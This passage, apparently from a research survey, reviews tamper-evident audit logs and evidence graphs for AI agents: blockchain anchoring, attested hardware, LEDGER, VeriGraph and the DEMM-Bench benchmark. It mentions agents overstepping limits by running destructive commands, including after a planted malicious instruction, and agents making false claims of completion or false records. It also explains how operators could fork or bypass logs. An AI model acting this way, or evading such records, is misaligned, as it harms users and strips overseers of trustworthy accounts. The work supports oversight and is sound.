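Anchoring addresses this by putting a copy of each epoch root where the operator can't change it. The Flight Recorder sends the roots to a public blockchain, a ledger copied across many independent computers. A program of about 30 lines on the blockchain stores the 32-byte root, a pointer to the previous root, the sender's identity and the time. The events never go on the blockchain. To check an event, an outsider follows its Merkle proof up to Mₜ, combines that with Rₜ₋₁, and compares the result with the published Rₜ.

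This protects only what the recorder has already anchored. If it anchors every 100 events and the agent acts once a second, someone who takes over the machine may be able to rewrite up to the last 100 seconds of the record. More frequent anchoring shortens this window but adds overhead.

Instead of using a blockchain, the operator could send each root to a transparency log, which is a public append-only log run by another organisation, or to a timestamping authority, which signs a hash together with the date. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a blockchain is worthwhile mainly when two organisations are in dispute and never agreed on an intermediary that both would trust. For internal audits, they consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient. If the parties have already chosen an auditor, a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler. Bindschaedler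 and colleagues did not test these alternatives.

Even with a blockchain, the recorder has to announce in advance which blockchain identity it uses. Otherwise, an operator could anchor two histories under two identities and later reveal the more convenient one. Somebody also has to keep the events, since they can't be recovered from the published root.

### Earlier tamper-evident logs

Bindschaedler and colleagues state that the recorder uses no new cryptography. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed in 1991 that a timestamping service link each document's hash to earlier ones, so that even the service couldn't backdate a document. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey applied hash chains to audit logs in 1999. They aimed to protect entries written before an attacker took over a machine, and they accepted that later entries could be false.

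In 2009, Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach developed tree-based logs with much shorter proofs. According to Zhang, their log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof. Certificate Transparency, specified in 2013, put the idea into wide use by publishing the certificates that browsers rely on to identify websites. *Accountability of Things* (2023) reviews hardware-based designs, which protect logs with a security chip, an isolated part of the processor or a separate logging device. The Flight Recorder's contribution is to combine these techniques with fields designed for agents and to measure what each layer adds.

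### What each layer detected

Bindschaedler and colleagues started with a plain log and added one layer at a time. They then tampered with a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. The table shows how many of the ten attempts the verifier detected.

| Change | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | All layers, with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
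| Delete an event | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Swap two events | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Present a forked history | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The hash chain missed edits and deletions of the last event, because no later entry contained its hash. (AuditWeave can detect an edit there because it also stores each event's own hash.) The Merkle layer caught both, because the recorder had saved a hash for every event when it completed the epoch. This assumes that the attacker doesn't change the saved hashes. An attacker who replaces them too in effect creates a forked history.

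In a fork, two versions of the log share a beginning and then diverge, and each is consistent on its own. The operator might show one version to a customer and the other to a regulator. The researchers anchored the original log, produced the alternative with a separate recorder, and compared the alternative's epoch roots with the published ones. The roots differed for every forked epoch. Without the published roots, a verifier cannot tell from the hashes in the two logs which version came first.

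The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. These are totals, although the paper describes them as added overhead. A plain log took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the increase is about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds because they completed an epoch, which required the recorder to build and sign a transaction. A production system could submit the transaction in the background. These delays are small for an agent, since a single call to a model often takes longer.

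The team estimated the cost of anchoring by sending 100 transactions to a test network and applying assumed prices to the computation those transactions used. Anchoring 100,000 events in epochs of 100 would cost about $6,885 on Ethereum's main network and $2.30 on a "layer 2" network, which processes transactions separately and settles them on Ethereum in batches. Anchoring every 10 events on the layer 2 network would raise the cost to about $23 and, at one event per second, cut the exposed period from 100 seconds to 10. The cost and the exposed period would vary in practice because fees fluctuate and agents tend to act in bursts.

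The team also planted failures in simulated logs and tried to find them. In one scenario, a malicious instruction in a document leads an agent to take a destructive action, and the investigator needs to find the safety check that evaluated the action. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, one of them correct (a precision of 0.013). A search for whether another agent had delegated the action returned 13 matches, also with one correct (0.077). With structured fields, the investigator could look up a particular check or follow the link to the requesting agent, and precision was 1.0 for both questions.

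These improvements come from the structured fields rather than the tamper protection, since the version with fields but no hash chain did just as well. An operator that only wants faster investigations could get most of this benefit from a well-organised database.

The results also depend heavily on simulated data. The researchers based the mix of tool calls on public documentation, planted the failures and wrote the questions. Independent investigators of a real incident might not know which field to search. The only real agent data came from five coding sessions with 38 events in total, which included no approvals or delegations and were used only to measure overhead.

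### Unaltered, ordered, complete and true

A log with all these layers would prove what the agent did only if the record were unaltered, in the right order, complete and true, and the cryptography can't establish all four.

The layers are best at detecting alteration. Once the recorder has anchored an event, anyone with the event and its proof can check whether the event has changed since.

They also fix the order in which the recorder wrote the events, though this may not be the order in which they happened. Agents can run several tools at once, but the recorder has to write the results one after another. About 15% of events in the simulated workload ran at the same time as others. The recorder can give such events a shared tag, so readers don't assume an earlier entry caused a later one. Anchoring also sets a latest possible date for when an event was recorded, because the recorder must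 have written it before publishing the root that covers it. Anchoring doesn't prove that the time written inside the event is correct.

The Flight Recorder explicitly does not aim to capture every event. If the agent runs a command without passing through the recorder, there is no event to hash. If someone suppresses an event before the recorder numbers it, the numbering has no gap and every check passes. Khare makes the same point about AgentTrace, a tool for recording coding agents. For example, a proxy captures only the requests that pass through it, and a wrapper around a function captures only calls to that function.

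Zhang tries to make the log harder to bypass by having the program that checks an agent's permissions also write the log. An agent then can't get an action approved without creating an entry. But this covers only actions that go through the permission check, and it assumes that the program works correctly and that nobody with administrator rights interferes.

The extra layers still rely on AuditWeave's assumption of honest capture, and the Flight Recorder can't guarantee that new entries are true after an attacker has taken over the machine. In the deletion case, the operator's software could record that an engineer approved the command when nobody did, and the false entry would get a valid hash, Merkle proof and anchor. Finding a missing or false entry requires evidence from outside the log.

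### Outside witnesses

An outside witness is a party that the operator doesn't control and that keeps its own evidence. The blockchain is the witness for epoch roots, but people still have to check them. For example, an operator could delay anchoring to leave more time for rewriting, and nobody would notice unless someone was monitoring how regularly new roots appeared. Certificate Transparency similarly relies on outsiders to compare the roots they have received, in case a log's operator shows different versions to different people.

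Regular entries can help a witness notice missing records. *It Takes Two to #MeToo* (2018) describes a system for handling complaints in which protected software signs its own log entries, but an administrator stores them and could erase them. The software adds a routine entry every hour, and the administrator's program checks that none is missing before renewing the software's permission to run. An outsider could apply the same check to an agent's recorder, but it would reveal only long gaps. An operator could still remove one action between two routine entries before the recorder hashed them.

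Statements from the people and organisations involved help establish whether a log's entries are true. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that a human approval include a cryptographic signature tied to the specific action, so that the operator can't record an approval just by filling in an engineer's name. When one organisation's agent delegates work to another's, the event includes the hash of the request in the first agent's log. Each organisation then has evidence about the other's record, and an entry missing from one log may be present in the other.

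Companies are often unwilling to share whole logs. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that companies could instead publish signed references with a few non-sensitive details, such as a model's version and the hash of its files. A bank's auditor could then confirm that the bank's trail refers to a real entry in the model supplier's trail without seeing the supplier's data, but would not learn about events that neither company recorded.

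### Attested hardware

Special hardware can reduce how much an outsider has to trust the operator's software. As *AI Identity* (2026) explains, a trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor that protects the code and data inside it from the rest of the machine. It also supports remote attestation, in which the hardware provides cryptographic proof of which code is running there. An outsider can then check whether that code matches a published version of the program.

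Bindschaedler and colleagues propose running the gateway between the agent and its tools in such an environment, though they haven't built this. An outsider could then check that the gateway was running the published recording code, rather than rely on the operator's assurance that recording was switched on. The record could still be incomplete, because an attacker might steal the key that signs the attestation, or the agent might act through a route outside the protected area.

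*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists what an outsider could check if a funding agency ran its evaluation model in this way. The outsider could confirm that the hardware's signature is valid and that the approved model, scoring rubric and prompt were loaded. They could also confirm that nobody changed the output, that the timestamp predates any dispute, and that the model evaluated the file the applicant submitted. The last check compares the recorded hash with the original in the agency's submission system, which is separate from the model's own log. An evaluation could pass all five checks and still misjudge the application.

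TRACE, an open specification, is meant to standardize the format of such evidence. The confidential computing company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and introduced it in June 2026. In August the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports open-source software, announced that it would govern the specification. The sample record in *TRACE v0.1* identifies the model and includes hashes of its weights, the software environment and the policy. It also records whether the system was enforcing the policy, how sensitive the data was, and where to find an entry in a public Merkle registry.

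The sample records the agent's tool calls as one hash and a count of three. A reader can tell that the agent made three calls but not what they did, so the operator has to keep the full transcript elsewhere. A log like the Flight Recorder's could serve as that transcript, and TRACE could provide evidence about the software that produced it.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) quotes OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, as saying that widespread use of TRACE would make it possible to prove what agents did. The record supports a narrower claim about what happened inside the attested environment. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* says that attestation at launch is well established but that continuous attestation of a running system is largely undefined. This matters for an agent that works for hours, because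 evidence of which code started is weaker than evidence of which code was running when the agent took a particular action, such as deleting a database.

TRACE is still a developer preview, and *AI Identity* reports that no standard for agents' audit logs has been widely adopted. Microsoft's *AGT Conformance*, a set of requirements for governing agents, treats a Merkle-chained log as part of the baseline and TRACE as an addition for organisations that need hardware proof.

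In *A Workflow for Full Traceability of AI Decisions*, Wenzel, Alam and colleagues (2025) built a working example with Intel's SGX, an earlier form of this hardware. Their application classifies mushrooms as poisonous or edible. It records how the model was trained and creates a separate record for each decision, with a hash that links the decision to the training record. The training program signs the training record inside the protected environment with a key that no participant can see, so anyone who later altered the model or its record would leave evidence of the change.

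The hardware can't check whether the training data is correct. If someone had labelled a deadly mushroom as edible, the system would still have produced an accurate, validly signed record of training with that label. Wenzel and colleagues acknowledge that their records can't detect incorrect data, but an investigator could use the records to trace which dataset the model learned from.

The protection was also slow. Training a simple version of the model took 157 times as long as in an ordinary software container, and 325 times as long as running it directly on the machine. Starting Python, importing libraries and loading data took up almost 99% of the protected run, so the ratio would probably be lower for a longer training job. Wenzel and colleagues didn't have access to graphics processors with this kind of protection, so they have no figure for the full image-based model. They suggest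 limiting the method to deployed versions of high-stakes systems.

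## A graph built afterwards from an agent's logs

The Flight Recorder fills in structured fields while an agent acts, but many agents leave only an ordinary session log. To check such an agent's final answer, a reader has to work out which of several hundred entries are relevant. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) uses a second AI model to do much of this work. The system builds a graph from a coding agent's session log, linking the agent's claims to the files, commands and tests behind them.

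LEDGER stands for "Layered Evidence and Decision Graphs for Execution Review". Its design includes no hash chain or other protection against alteration, so it isn't an evidence ledger despite its name.

### Three layers and six types of edge

The prototype runs beside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, without changing it. Codex can run an outside program at set points in a session, such as before and after each tool call, and LEDGER uses this to save copies of the transcript. It then builds three layers.

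The bottom layer consists of Trace Records. An ordinary program parses the transcript and writes records of the messages, tool calls and results, each with a link to the original line. If the program doesn't recognize a line's format, it records that too, so a reviewer can see the gap.

Evidence Nodes group these records into pieces of work that a reviewer can inspect. A command and its output normally form one node. Other nodes represent artifacts that the reviewer can open afterwards, such as a script, a table or a plot.

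Workflow Nodes group the Evidence Nodes into phases of the task, such as taking in the context, planning, inspecting data or code, carrying out the work, checking it, and making a claim about it.

Edges connect the nodes within each of the upper two layers, and links lead from each phase down to the evidence and records beneath it. The table lists the six types, with examples from an analysis of air-quality data. The edges point forward in time, so a reviewer who starts from a claim follows them backward.

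| Edge | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| frames | A requirement or plan sets the context for later work | From the user's instruction on missing values to the cleaning plan |
| uses | A piece of work takes a file or other resource as input | Between the data file and the script that reads it |
| produces | A piece of work creates or changes something | From the script's run to the hourly table |
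| informs | A result shapes a later plan or action | From a preview of the file to the cleaning plan |
| checked_by | A later step checks a change or result | From the report to the command that previews it |
| supports | Evidence justifies a claim or choice | From the hourly table to the stated peak hour |

Only the Trace Records come from deterministic parsing, which gives the same result every time. A language model, which Kim and colleagues call the tracer agent, groups the records into nodes, assigns each node a type and a phase, and adds the edges between nodes. All six edge types are therefore inferred.

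This includes "uses" and "produces", which look like plain facts. The tracer infers which file a command touched from the text of the command and its output. Kim and colleagues suggest monitoring file reads and writes directly instead, which would turn these links into recorded edges. No monitoring tool could record "supports" this way, because a table justifying a claim isn't an event in the session.

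### From a reported finding back to the data

In the first of two case studies, Codex (running GPT-5.5) received a file of hourly sensor readings, pollutant measurements and weather data. It had to clean the data, calculate each pollutant's mean for every hour of the day, find the peak hours, and write a short report with a plot and two tables.

A reviewer starts from the final claim about the daily pattern and follows the edges back to the report, the hourly table and the plot, and then to the run of the script that created them. This was the second run. The first failed because the script needed an optional software package that wasn't installed, and the graph links the error message to the patches that fixed it. From the script, the reviewer can go back to the agent's plan for cleaning the data, and then to the steps in which the agent previewed the source file, counted its rows and looked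 at the end of the file.

With this path, the reviewer doesn't have to read the whole session in order and can see the table of missing values next to the findings that depend on it. But the path could look the same if the script had mishandled those values. Datasets often mark a missing reading with a placeholder number, and a script that averaged the placeholders as if they were measurements would still produce a table, a plot and a claim that were consistent with each other. The reviewer would have to read the script to catch the error.

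In the second case study, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The function finds a shortest path that visits given points in a set order. The first version passed its tests. The agent then looked at how the library's existing functions handle missing points, added a safeguard, wrote a test for it and ran the tests again. The finished code contains a single function and the agent's final message reports one passing run, but the graph records the two stages separately, so a reviewer can see that the first run tested the ordered visits and only the later test covered missing points.

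### What a "supports" edge proves

Both case studies are demonstrations by the system's developers. Kim and colleagues didn't measure how many edges were correct or test whether reviewers find more mistakes with the graph than without it. They leave the question of whether the tracer would build the same graph twice from the same session for future work. They acknowledge that the tracer's choices "can be incomplete, unstable, or wrong", and they treat the graph as an aid to auditing instead of a source of truth.

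*ReasoningFlow* (2026) gives a rough idea of the error rate on a related task. Gemini 3.1 Pro divided other models' written reasoning into steps and labelled the links between them, and one person corrected its work on 30 samples. Compared with the corrected versions, the model's links had an F1 score of 0.869 out of 1. F1 combines the share of the model's links that were right with the share of the right links that it found. The score would probably have been lower if the person had labelled the samples from scratch, because someone editing an existing graph may leave doubtful links alone.

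Even a low error rate matters when a reviewer follows several edges in a row. If 87% of edges were correct and the errors were independent, a path of five edges would be entirely correct only about half the time (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50).

An evidence ledger can't fix this, because an inferred "supports" edge is a model's judgement. Suppose the tracer had drawn such an edge from the first NetworkX test run to a claim that the function handles missing points. Hashing and anchoring the edge would show that nobody had changed it since, but that run still wouldn't have covered missing points.

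Even a perfect record of what went into a claim wouldn't show whether those inputs support it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes influence from support. A tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it.

### Marking and scoring inferred links

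One remedy is to keep guesses visibly separate from records. *AgentTrails* (2026), which also rebuilds a graph from raw logs, lets readers distinguish exact edges from candidate edges based on meaning and from edits made by a language model.

When an event happens, ProofWeave, the oversight design by Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), links the action to the control's decision and the policy. Software then builds an evidence graph from the ledger. If a model suggests a further link, the software marks it as inferred and validates it before adding it to the graph. The three-page poster doesn't explain how this validation works, so it's hard to judge how many wrong links would get through.

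ProofWeave's queries return "pass", "fail" or, when evidence is missing, "indeterminate". Lupo and colleagues apply them to RepoAudit, an AI tool that audits code. A RepoAudit run passes only if the record shows a declared intent, an identified policy and completion without unresolved errors, and if every finding went through the checks that the policy requires. A run that skipped a required check fails. If the model's provider had an outage halfway through, the result is "indeterminate", so that a reviewer doesn't take the missing evidence to mean there were no problems.

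One reason to record links at the time of the event is that it reduces the matching work later. Matching 101 actions to 101 control decisions afterwards could require considering 101 × 101 = 10,201 pairs, whereas a recorded link leaves one. Lupo and colleagues calculated this figure rather than measuring it. They list expected outcomes for the prototype but report no test results.

In Soei, Khan and K S attach a confidence score and the supporting events to each inferred edge, as described earlier. When several signals point to the same link, their design combines them:

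c = 1 − (1 − w₁c₁)(1 − w₂c₂)…

Here c₁ and c₂ are the confidence of each signal, and w₁ and w₂ weight the signals by reliability. Two signals with weight 1 and confidences 0.6 and 0.5 give a score of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. If no candidate link reaches a set threshold, the software chooses none. The formula treats the signals as independent, so two signals that rest on the same clue would make the score too high. Khan and K S have not yet tested how accurate the scores are.

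A study of 45 coding sessions shows how much an inferred edge depends on the method used to infer it. The aim was to find sessions that built on each other's work. A simple timing rule, which links two sessions if the second starts within ten minutes of the first one's end, linked seven pairs. In six of them, one session had read a file that the other wrote. But 24 pairs shared files in this way, so the timing rule missed 18. The median gap between one session writing a file and another reading it was 8.8 days.

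Khan and K S also estimated how often an agent hands back code without checking it after the last edit. Their first set of rules for recognising a check gave 42.1% of 893 code-editing episodes. Their fourth set gave 25.1% for the same episodes, and correcting for its measured errors lowered the estimate to 23.4% (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%). The change between rule sets is a good reason to store the version of the inference method with each edge, as Soei does. The prototype's "proof" links have a more basic weakness. It detects whether a check ran but not whether it passed, so it counts a failed test as proof.

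### Building the graph during the work

Another remedy is to have the agent build the graph as it works. *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that answer questions by writing code to analyse data. When the agent runs code, the software traces which variables were used to compute each new one. The agent can then use the "bind" command to state a variable's value in a sentence, and the "infer" command to draw a conclusion from earlier sentences and give a reason.

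In one example, the agent must decide which of three warehouses to restock first. Warehouse A holds 120 items and uses 30 a day, and a delivery would take 6 days. The code calculates that the stock will last 120 ÷ 30 = 4 days, so it would run out 2 days before the delivery arrived. The agent binds this result to the sentence "Warehouse A will stock out in 4 days", and the software inserts the 4 from the variable. The other two warehouses have enough stock to last until a delivery, so the agent infers that A should come first. A reviewer who doubts the recommendation can check the division, the sentence and the inference separately.

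The software rejects any "bind" that doesn't refer to an existing variable, but it doesn't check the words around the number. Another of the paper's examples, a report on card payments, includes a bound claim that fee rates range from 10% to 99%, with a mean of 54.3%. Fees that high are implausible for card payments, so the agent probably mistook some other unit for percentages. The sentence is probably wrong even though a reviewer could fully trace its figures back to the fee file.

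Jin and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to work this way. They started with about 36,000 examples based on a stronger model's work, then used reinforcement learning with rewards for code that ran, inferences that a judge model accepted, and good final answers. They tested the model on four benchmarks with about 1,500 tasks in total. Besides an overall score, they measured the "grounding rate", the share of factual claims in the answers that a language model judged to have enough support in the system's own evidence.

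| System | Overall score | Grounding rate |
|---|---|---|
| VeriGraph-8B | 73.68 | 87.61% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus with a code tool | 73.22 | 73.57% |
| GPT-5.4 with a code tool | 72.01 | 78.52% |
| Qwen3-8B with a code tool | 62.35 | 59.52% |
| VeriGraph-8B, rewarded only for final answers | 65.35 | 76.46% |
| VeriGraph-8B, without training on full sessions | 37.78 | 95.01% |

VeriGraph-8B slightly outscored much larger models and supported more of its claims than they did. Rewarding only the final answers lowered both its score and the share of claims it supported. The version without training on full sessions had the highest grounding rate but solved far fewer tasks, because a claim can be well supported without answering the question.

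The comparison of grounding rates is somewhat uneven. The judge looked for support for VeriGraph's answers in its final graph, but searched the whole session log for the agents with an ordinary code tool. VeriGraph also draws its answers directly from claims in its graph, so the answers are likely to agree with the graph. On research reports, VeriGraph scored 3.31 out of 5 for content, while the larger models scored about 4.5 to 4.8 without any tools. Jin and colleagues attribute this gap to the judge's tendency to score free-flowing prose higher.

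VeriGraph replaces guesses about the computation with links that software derives from the code. Its "infer" edges are still judgements, and they now come from the agent under review, whose stated reasons may not be what led it to its conclusions. VeriGraph also needs an agent that can use these commands, whereas LEDGER works with an unmodified agent.

### Whether graphs help people judge

A graph is useful to a reviewer only if it leads to better decisions. *GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with graphs of a model's arguments, in which nodes hold premises and conclusions and edges show support or objection. The 204 online participants worked on either verbal logic puzzles or visual puzzles about completing a pattern of shapes. For each puzzle type, some saw the model's reasoning as text and others saw the same content as a graph.

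Each participant answered 15 questions, first alone and then after seeing the reasoning. For five of the questions, the reasoning led to a wrong answer. The table shows how the results with graphs differed from those with text, in percentage points.

| What participants did | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the model to a wrong answer | −14.4 | No significant difference |
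| Rejected the model's wrong answer and chose the right one | +12.7 | −23.3 |
| Rejected the model's correct answer | No significant difference | +18.6 |

Graphs helped with the verbal puzzles only on hard questions, where participants followed wrong answers 19.9 percentage points less often. Each person saw four hard questions with flawed reasoning, so this is about 0.8 fewer mistakes per person. Only people who scored high on a scale of how much they like effortful thinking benefited.

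With the visual puzzles, graphs made people's judgement worse on both easy and hard questions. Participants spent an average of 28.2 seconds per question with a graph, compared with 36.7 with text. Wang, Ma and colleagues suggest that the graph gave people a sense of understanding that replaced checking the picture.

For both kinds of puzzle, participants preferred the format that served them worse. They found text more satisfying for the verbal puzzles and graphs more satisfying for the visual ones. A company that chose a format by surveying its users would therefore pick the wrong one in both cases. Similarly, in the credit experiment by Belton and colleagues, the people who judged most accurately were the least confident.

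These findings apply only loosely to LEDGER, because its graphs link to real commands and files, and its users would review long sessions instead of puzzles with one right answer. Checking whether a test covers a claim is probably closer to the verbal puzzles, while checking a plot is closer to the visual ones. A reviewer of the air-quality analysis should therefore probably open the plot in LEDGER's interface instead of relying on the node that describes it.

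Khan and K S have proposed, but not yet run, a more direct test. At least 16 developers would review replayed coding sessions containing planted false claims of completion, and the researchers would measure whether the developers accept fewer of these claims when the display separates claims from proof.

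## A benchmark of whether audit records are sufficient

A why-graph can only contain what someone recorded or can infer, so an auditor needs to know whether the records behind it are good enough for the question at hand. Solozobov's *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "container fallacy" for the mistaken assumption that having a trace or a signed ledger is enough. A companion paper, Solozobov's *DEMM-Bench* (2026), tests how often simple checks produce this error.

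In the maturity model (DEMM), sufficiency depends on the question being asked, the property of the decision at issue, and the evidence that survives. A log might be enough to show which agent deleted a table but not who allowed it. DEMM also grades an organisation's records on five levels. At the lowest, staff assemble evidence by hand after a challenge, which takes days or weeks. At the highest, software continuously monitors whether the records remain sufficient. Each property gets its own level, and the overall level is the lowest among the properties that auditors ask about, so good records of who acted can't make up for missing records of the policy. Solozobov has proposed thresholds but has not yet calibrated them.

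### Eight properties of a decision

DEMM-Bench covers eight properties. The table applies them to an invented case in which a company's customer service agent refunds 450 for a damaged chair.

| Property | Question | What the ledger entry holds |
|---|---|---|
| Actor identity | Who performed the action? | The agent's identifier |
| Principal authority | On whose behalf, and who delegated or approved it? | A signed delegation from the refunds team |
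| Action boundary | What did the agent request, and what did the system allow, block or carry out? | A refund of 450, requested and paid |
| Policy basis | Which rule, contract or approval applied? | Nothing |
| Decision basis | What evidence, reasoning or model output supported the decision? | A photo of the chair and the model's damage rating |
| Data and resource touch | Which data, tools or accounts did the agent read or change? | The order record and the payment account |
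| Lifecycle context | Which versions of the model, prompt and tools were in use? | The version numbers |
| Verification strength | Can anyone check the evidence, or is it only asserted? | A valid signature |

The entry's signature is valid and its hash matches the one stored in the next entry. But on the day of the refund, the company replaced version 3 of its policy with version 4, which lowered the amount the agent could refund without approval from 500 to 200. Despite the valid signature, an auditor can't tell from the entry whether the agent stayed within the policy, because the policy version was never recorded.

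The auditor could look up when version 4 took effect and compare the times, but that would be an inferred edge. It wouldn't show which version the agent applied, since the agent might still have been using a stored copy of version 3.

The benchmark's ledger check would accept this entry as sufficient because it requires a signed or hash-chained entry linked to the decision but doesn't test whether the entry identifies the policy. A check of each property would reject the record because the policy basis is missing.

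For decision basis, DEMM requires an "authorisation envelope", meaning the inputs the model had, the constraints that applied to it and the outputs it could have produced. It treats the model's reasoning from the photo to the damage rating as opaque and doesn't require an explanation of it.

### The 64 cases

DEMM-Bench has 64 program-generated cases, which combine eight kinds of record with eight conditions. The records include W3C-style provenance graphs, signed delegations, logs from a firewall that checks an agent's tool calls, and ledgers like the one Ojewale and colleagues designed. In one condition the record is complete, and in the other seven some evidence is missing or contradictory.

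Solozobov ran five simple checks on these cases. Three accept a record if it contains a trace, a ledger entry, or data that fits a recognised schema (a formal description of the fields a record should have). The fourth is stricter and requires four documents: a model or system card, an audit trail, a provenance graph and a compliance package. The fifth applies the rules for that kind of record, such as the rule that a provenance graph must be well formed.

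A check "overclaims" when it accepts a record that lacks sufficient evidence for at least one required property. The table shows how often the three weaker checks overclaimed, out of eight cases in each condition. The last column gives the accuracy of a separate program that judges each property individually.

| Condition | Change to the record | Trace check | Ledger check | Schema check | Accuracy of property scorer |
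|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Missing delegation | No evidence of who authorised the agent | 8 | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| Missing policy | No rules or policy decisions | 8 | 8 | 8 | 37.5% |
| Missing context | No versions of the model, prompt or tools | 8 | 0 | 8 | 37.5% |
| Conflicting identity | Entries disagree about who acted or approved | 8 | 8 | 8 | 25% |
| Partial graph | Some links are missing | 8 | 8 | 0 | 37.5% |
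| Final only | The final action remains without the steps before it | 8 | 0 | 8 | 87.5% |
| Artifact only | Only documents written afterwards remain | 0 | 0 | 8 | 75% |
| All cases | | 48 of 64 (75%) | 32 of 64 (50%) | 48 of 64 (75%) | 56.25% |

The ledger check did better than the trace check, but this doesn't show that ledgers are better evidence. The ledger check accepts any case with a linked ledger entry, so it must have rejected the missing-context, final-only and artifact-only cases because they had no such entry left. When an entry remained but the policy was missing, it wrongly accepted the case every time.

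The property scorer accepted only the eight complete cases, so it never overclaimed. It treats a property as insufficient by default and rejects a record if any required property is insufficient. But it judged only 288 of the 512 individual properties correctly (56%). Each judgement is either "sufficient" or "insufficient", so random guessing would get about half of them right. For the action boundary property, the scorer was right in 16 of 64 cases.

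It could still reject every incomplete record because flagging any one property is enough to reject a record, even if that property is the wrong one. An auditor could therefore rely on its rejections in these cases, but not on its account of what was missing. The two stricter checks accepted the same eight cases, so judging each property gave no better verdicts than checking for four documents.

### What the percentages mean

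The refund case alone shows that a valid ledger entry may not be sufficient. How often this happens is harder to say, because the percentages depend heavily on how Solozobov built the benchmark.

Each of the three weaker checks overclaimed on either all eight cases in a condition or none, and the property scorer was equally accurate for every kind of record. The 64 cases therefore behave much like eight cases repeated eight times. The trace check overclaimed in 75% of cases because six of the eight conditions leave a trace in place while damaging something else, so a different choice of conditions would have produced a different percentage.

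The correct answers come from the same construction rules that determine what each condition removes. Solozobov reports perfect agreement between two sets of labels, but a program generated both by applying those rules. The agreement shows that the program is consistent, but not that two auditors would agree on whether a record is sufficient.

The labels also appear stricter than DEMM's own definition, in which sufficiency depends on the question. The rules mark actor identity as sufficient in 48 of the 64 cases, so an auditor who only wanted to know who acted could use most of the records. Yet only the eight complete cases count as sufficient overall. The benchmark apparently counts it as an overclaim when a check accepts a record with a missing policy, even if the question is who acted.

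Solozobov argues that an organisation could have all four documents on the checklist and still lack the policy behind a decision. That's plausible, but the benchmark doesn't test it. The checklist check rejected every damaged case, so each one was missing at least one of the four documents.

The three weaker checks are deliberately simple, and Solozobov describes them as a lower bound. They stand in for a careless reviewer, but the benchmark includes no reviewers, so it can't show whether people make this mistake.

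Solozobov also designed the maturity model, the benchmark, the checks and the property scorer. Chernov's comparison of decision artifacts with ordinary logs, described earlier, has a similar weakness, since Chernov wrote both the questions and the software. The poor accuracy of Solozobov's scorer at least suggests that the benchmark wasn't tuned to favor it. The cases, rules and code are public, so others can run their own checks.

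### Quipu's results

In *Quipu*, Brown (2026) applied the benchmark to a different system, a database of the same name for facts written by AI agents. Quipu checks each proposed write against its rules and stores a signed verdict, even when it refuses the write. Brown exported 56 decisions from a scripted test as records with three parts: a trace from the program that requested the write, the signed verdict, and the policy in force at the time. Brown then reproduced the benchmark's eight conditions by deleting content from these records, which gave another 64 cases.

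| Check | Cases accepted | Overclaim rate |
|---|---|---|
| A trace, ledger entry or schema is present | 64 | 87.5% |
| All three parts are present | 56 | 75% |
| The record passes Quipu's validity rules | 8 | 0% |
| Every property is sufficient | 8 | 0% |

The weaker checks did worse than in the original benchmark because Brown's deletions removed content but left a trace, verdict and policy record in place. They accepted every case, so their answers carried no information. The checklist of parts, which resembles the one that never overclaimed in DEMM-Bench, overclaimed 75% of the time. This result supports Solozobov's argument about complete-looking checklists better than the original cases did.

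Brown's program for judging individual properties got all 512 right, but this can't be fairly compared with the original scorer's 56.25%. Brown wrote the database, the deletions and the judging program, although the correct answers came from the benchmark's published rules. Solozobov's scorer worked from deliberately restricted inputs. The perfect score shows that Quipu's format has an identifiable place for each property, so a program can detect when that place is empty.

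The exercise also exposed two faults in Quipu. Its signature covered the verdict but not the writer's identity, so someone could have changed the identity without invalidating the signature. When Quipu refused a write, it also didn't store who had attempted it. Brown corrected both faults, and the published results come from the corrected version.

Brown also changed one rule partway through the scripted test. All 50 accepted writes satisfied the rules in force when they were made but would have failed under the amended rule. An auditor with only the current rules would have wrongly found 50 violations.

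A sufficient record can also be false. In a further experiment, Brown asked Claude models to record information about several households, one of them in a district where the agent had no write permission. In one of the twelve trials, Claude Haiku 4.5 listed that household under a district where it did have permission. Quipu accepted the false entry because none of its rules specified where the household belonged, and a check for the eight properties would not catch the error.

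### Evidence from real systems

There is less evidence about gaps in real records. Solozobov used DEMM to examine three public incidents in which coding agents from Replit, Cursor and Anthropic reportedly ran destructive commands. In each case, the public account identified the agent and its action but not the policy that was supposed to govern it. The reconstructions rely on public reports, one of them an anonymous forum post, so the companies may have better records internally.

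The overall scores for these incidents also depend on how Solozobov counts a model's hidden reasoning. DEMM gives the Replit incident 57.1%, while Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, gives it 42.9%. Both papers use a seven-property version of the list and find two properties recoverable, two partly recoverable, two missing and one opaque. The difference comes from the value assigned to the opaque one:

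DEMM: (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 + 1) ÷ 7 = 57.1%

Later paper: (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 + 0) ÷ 7 = 42.9%

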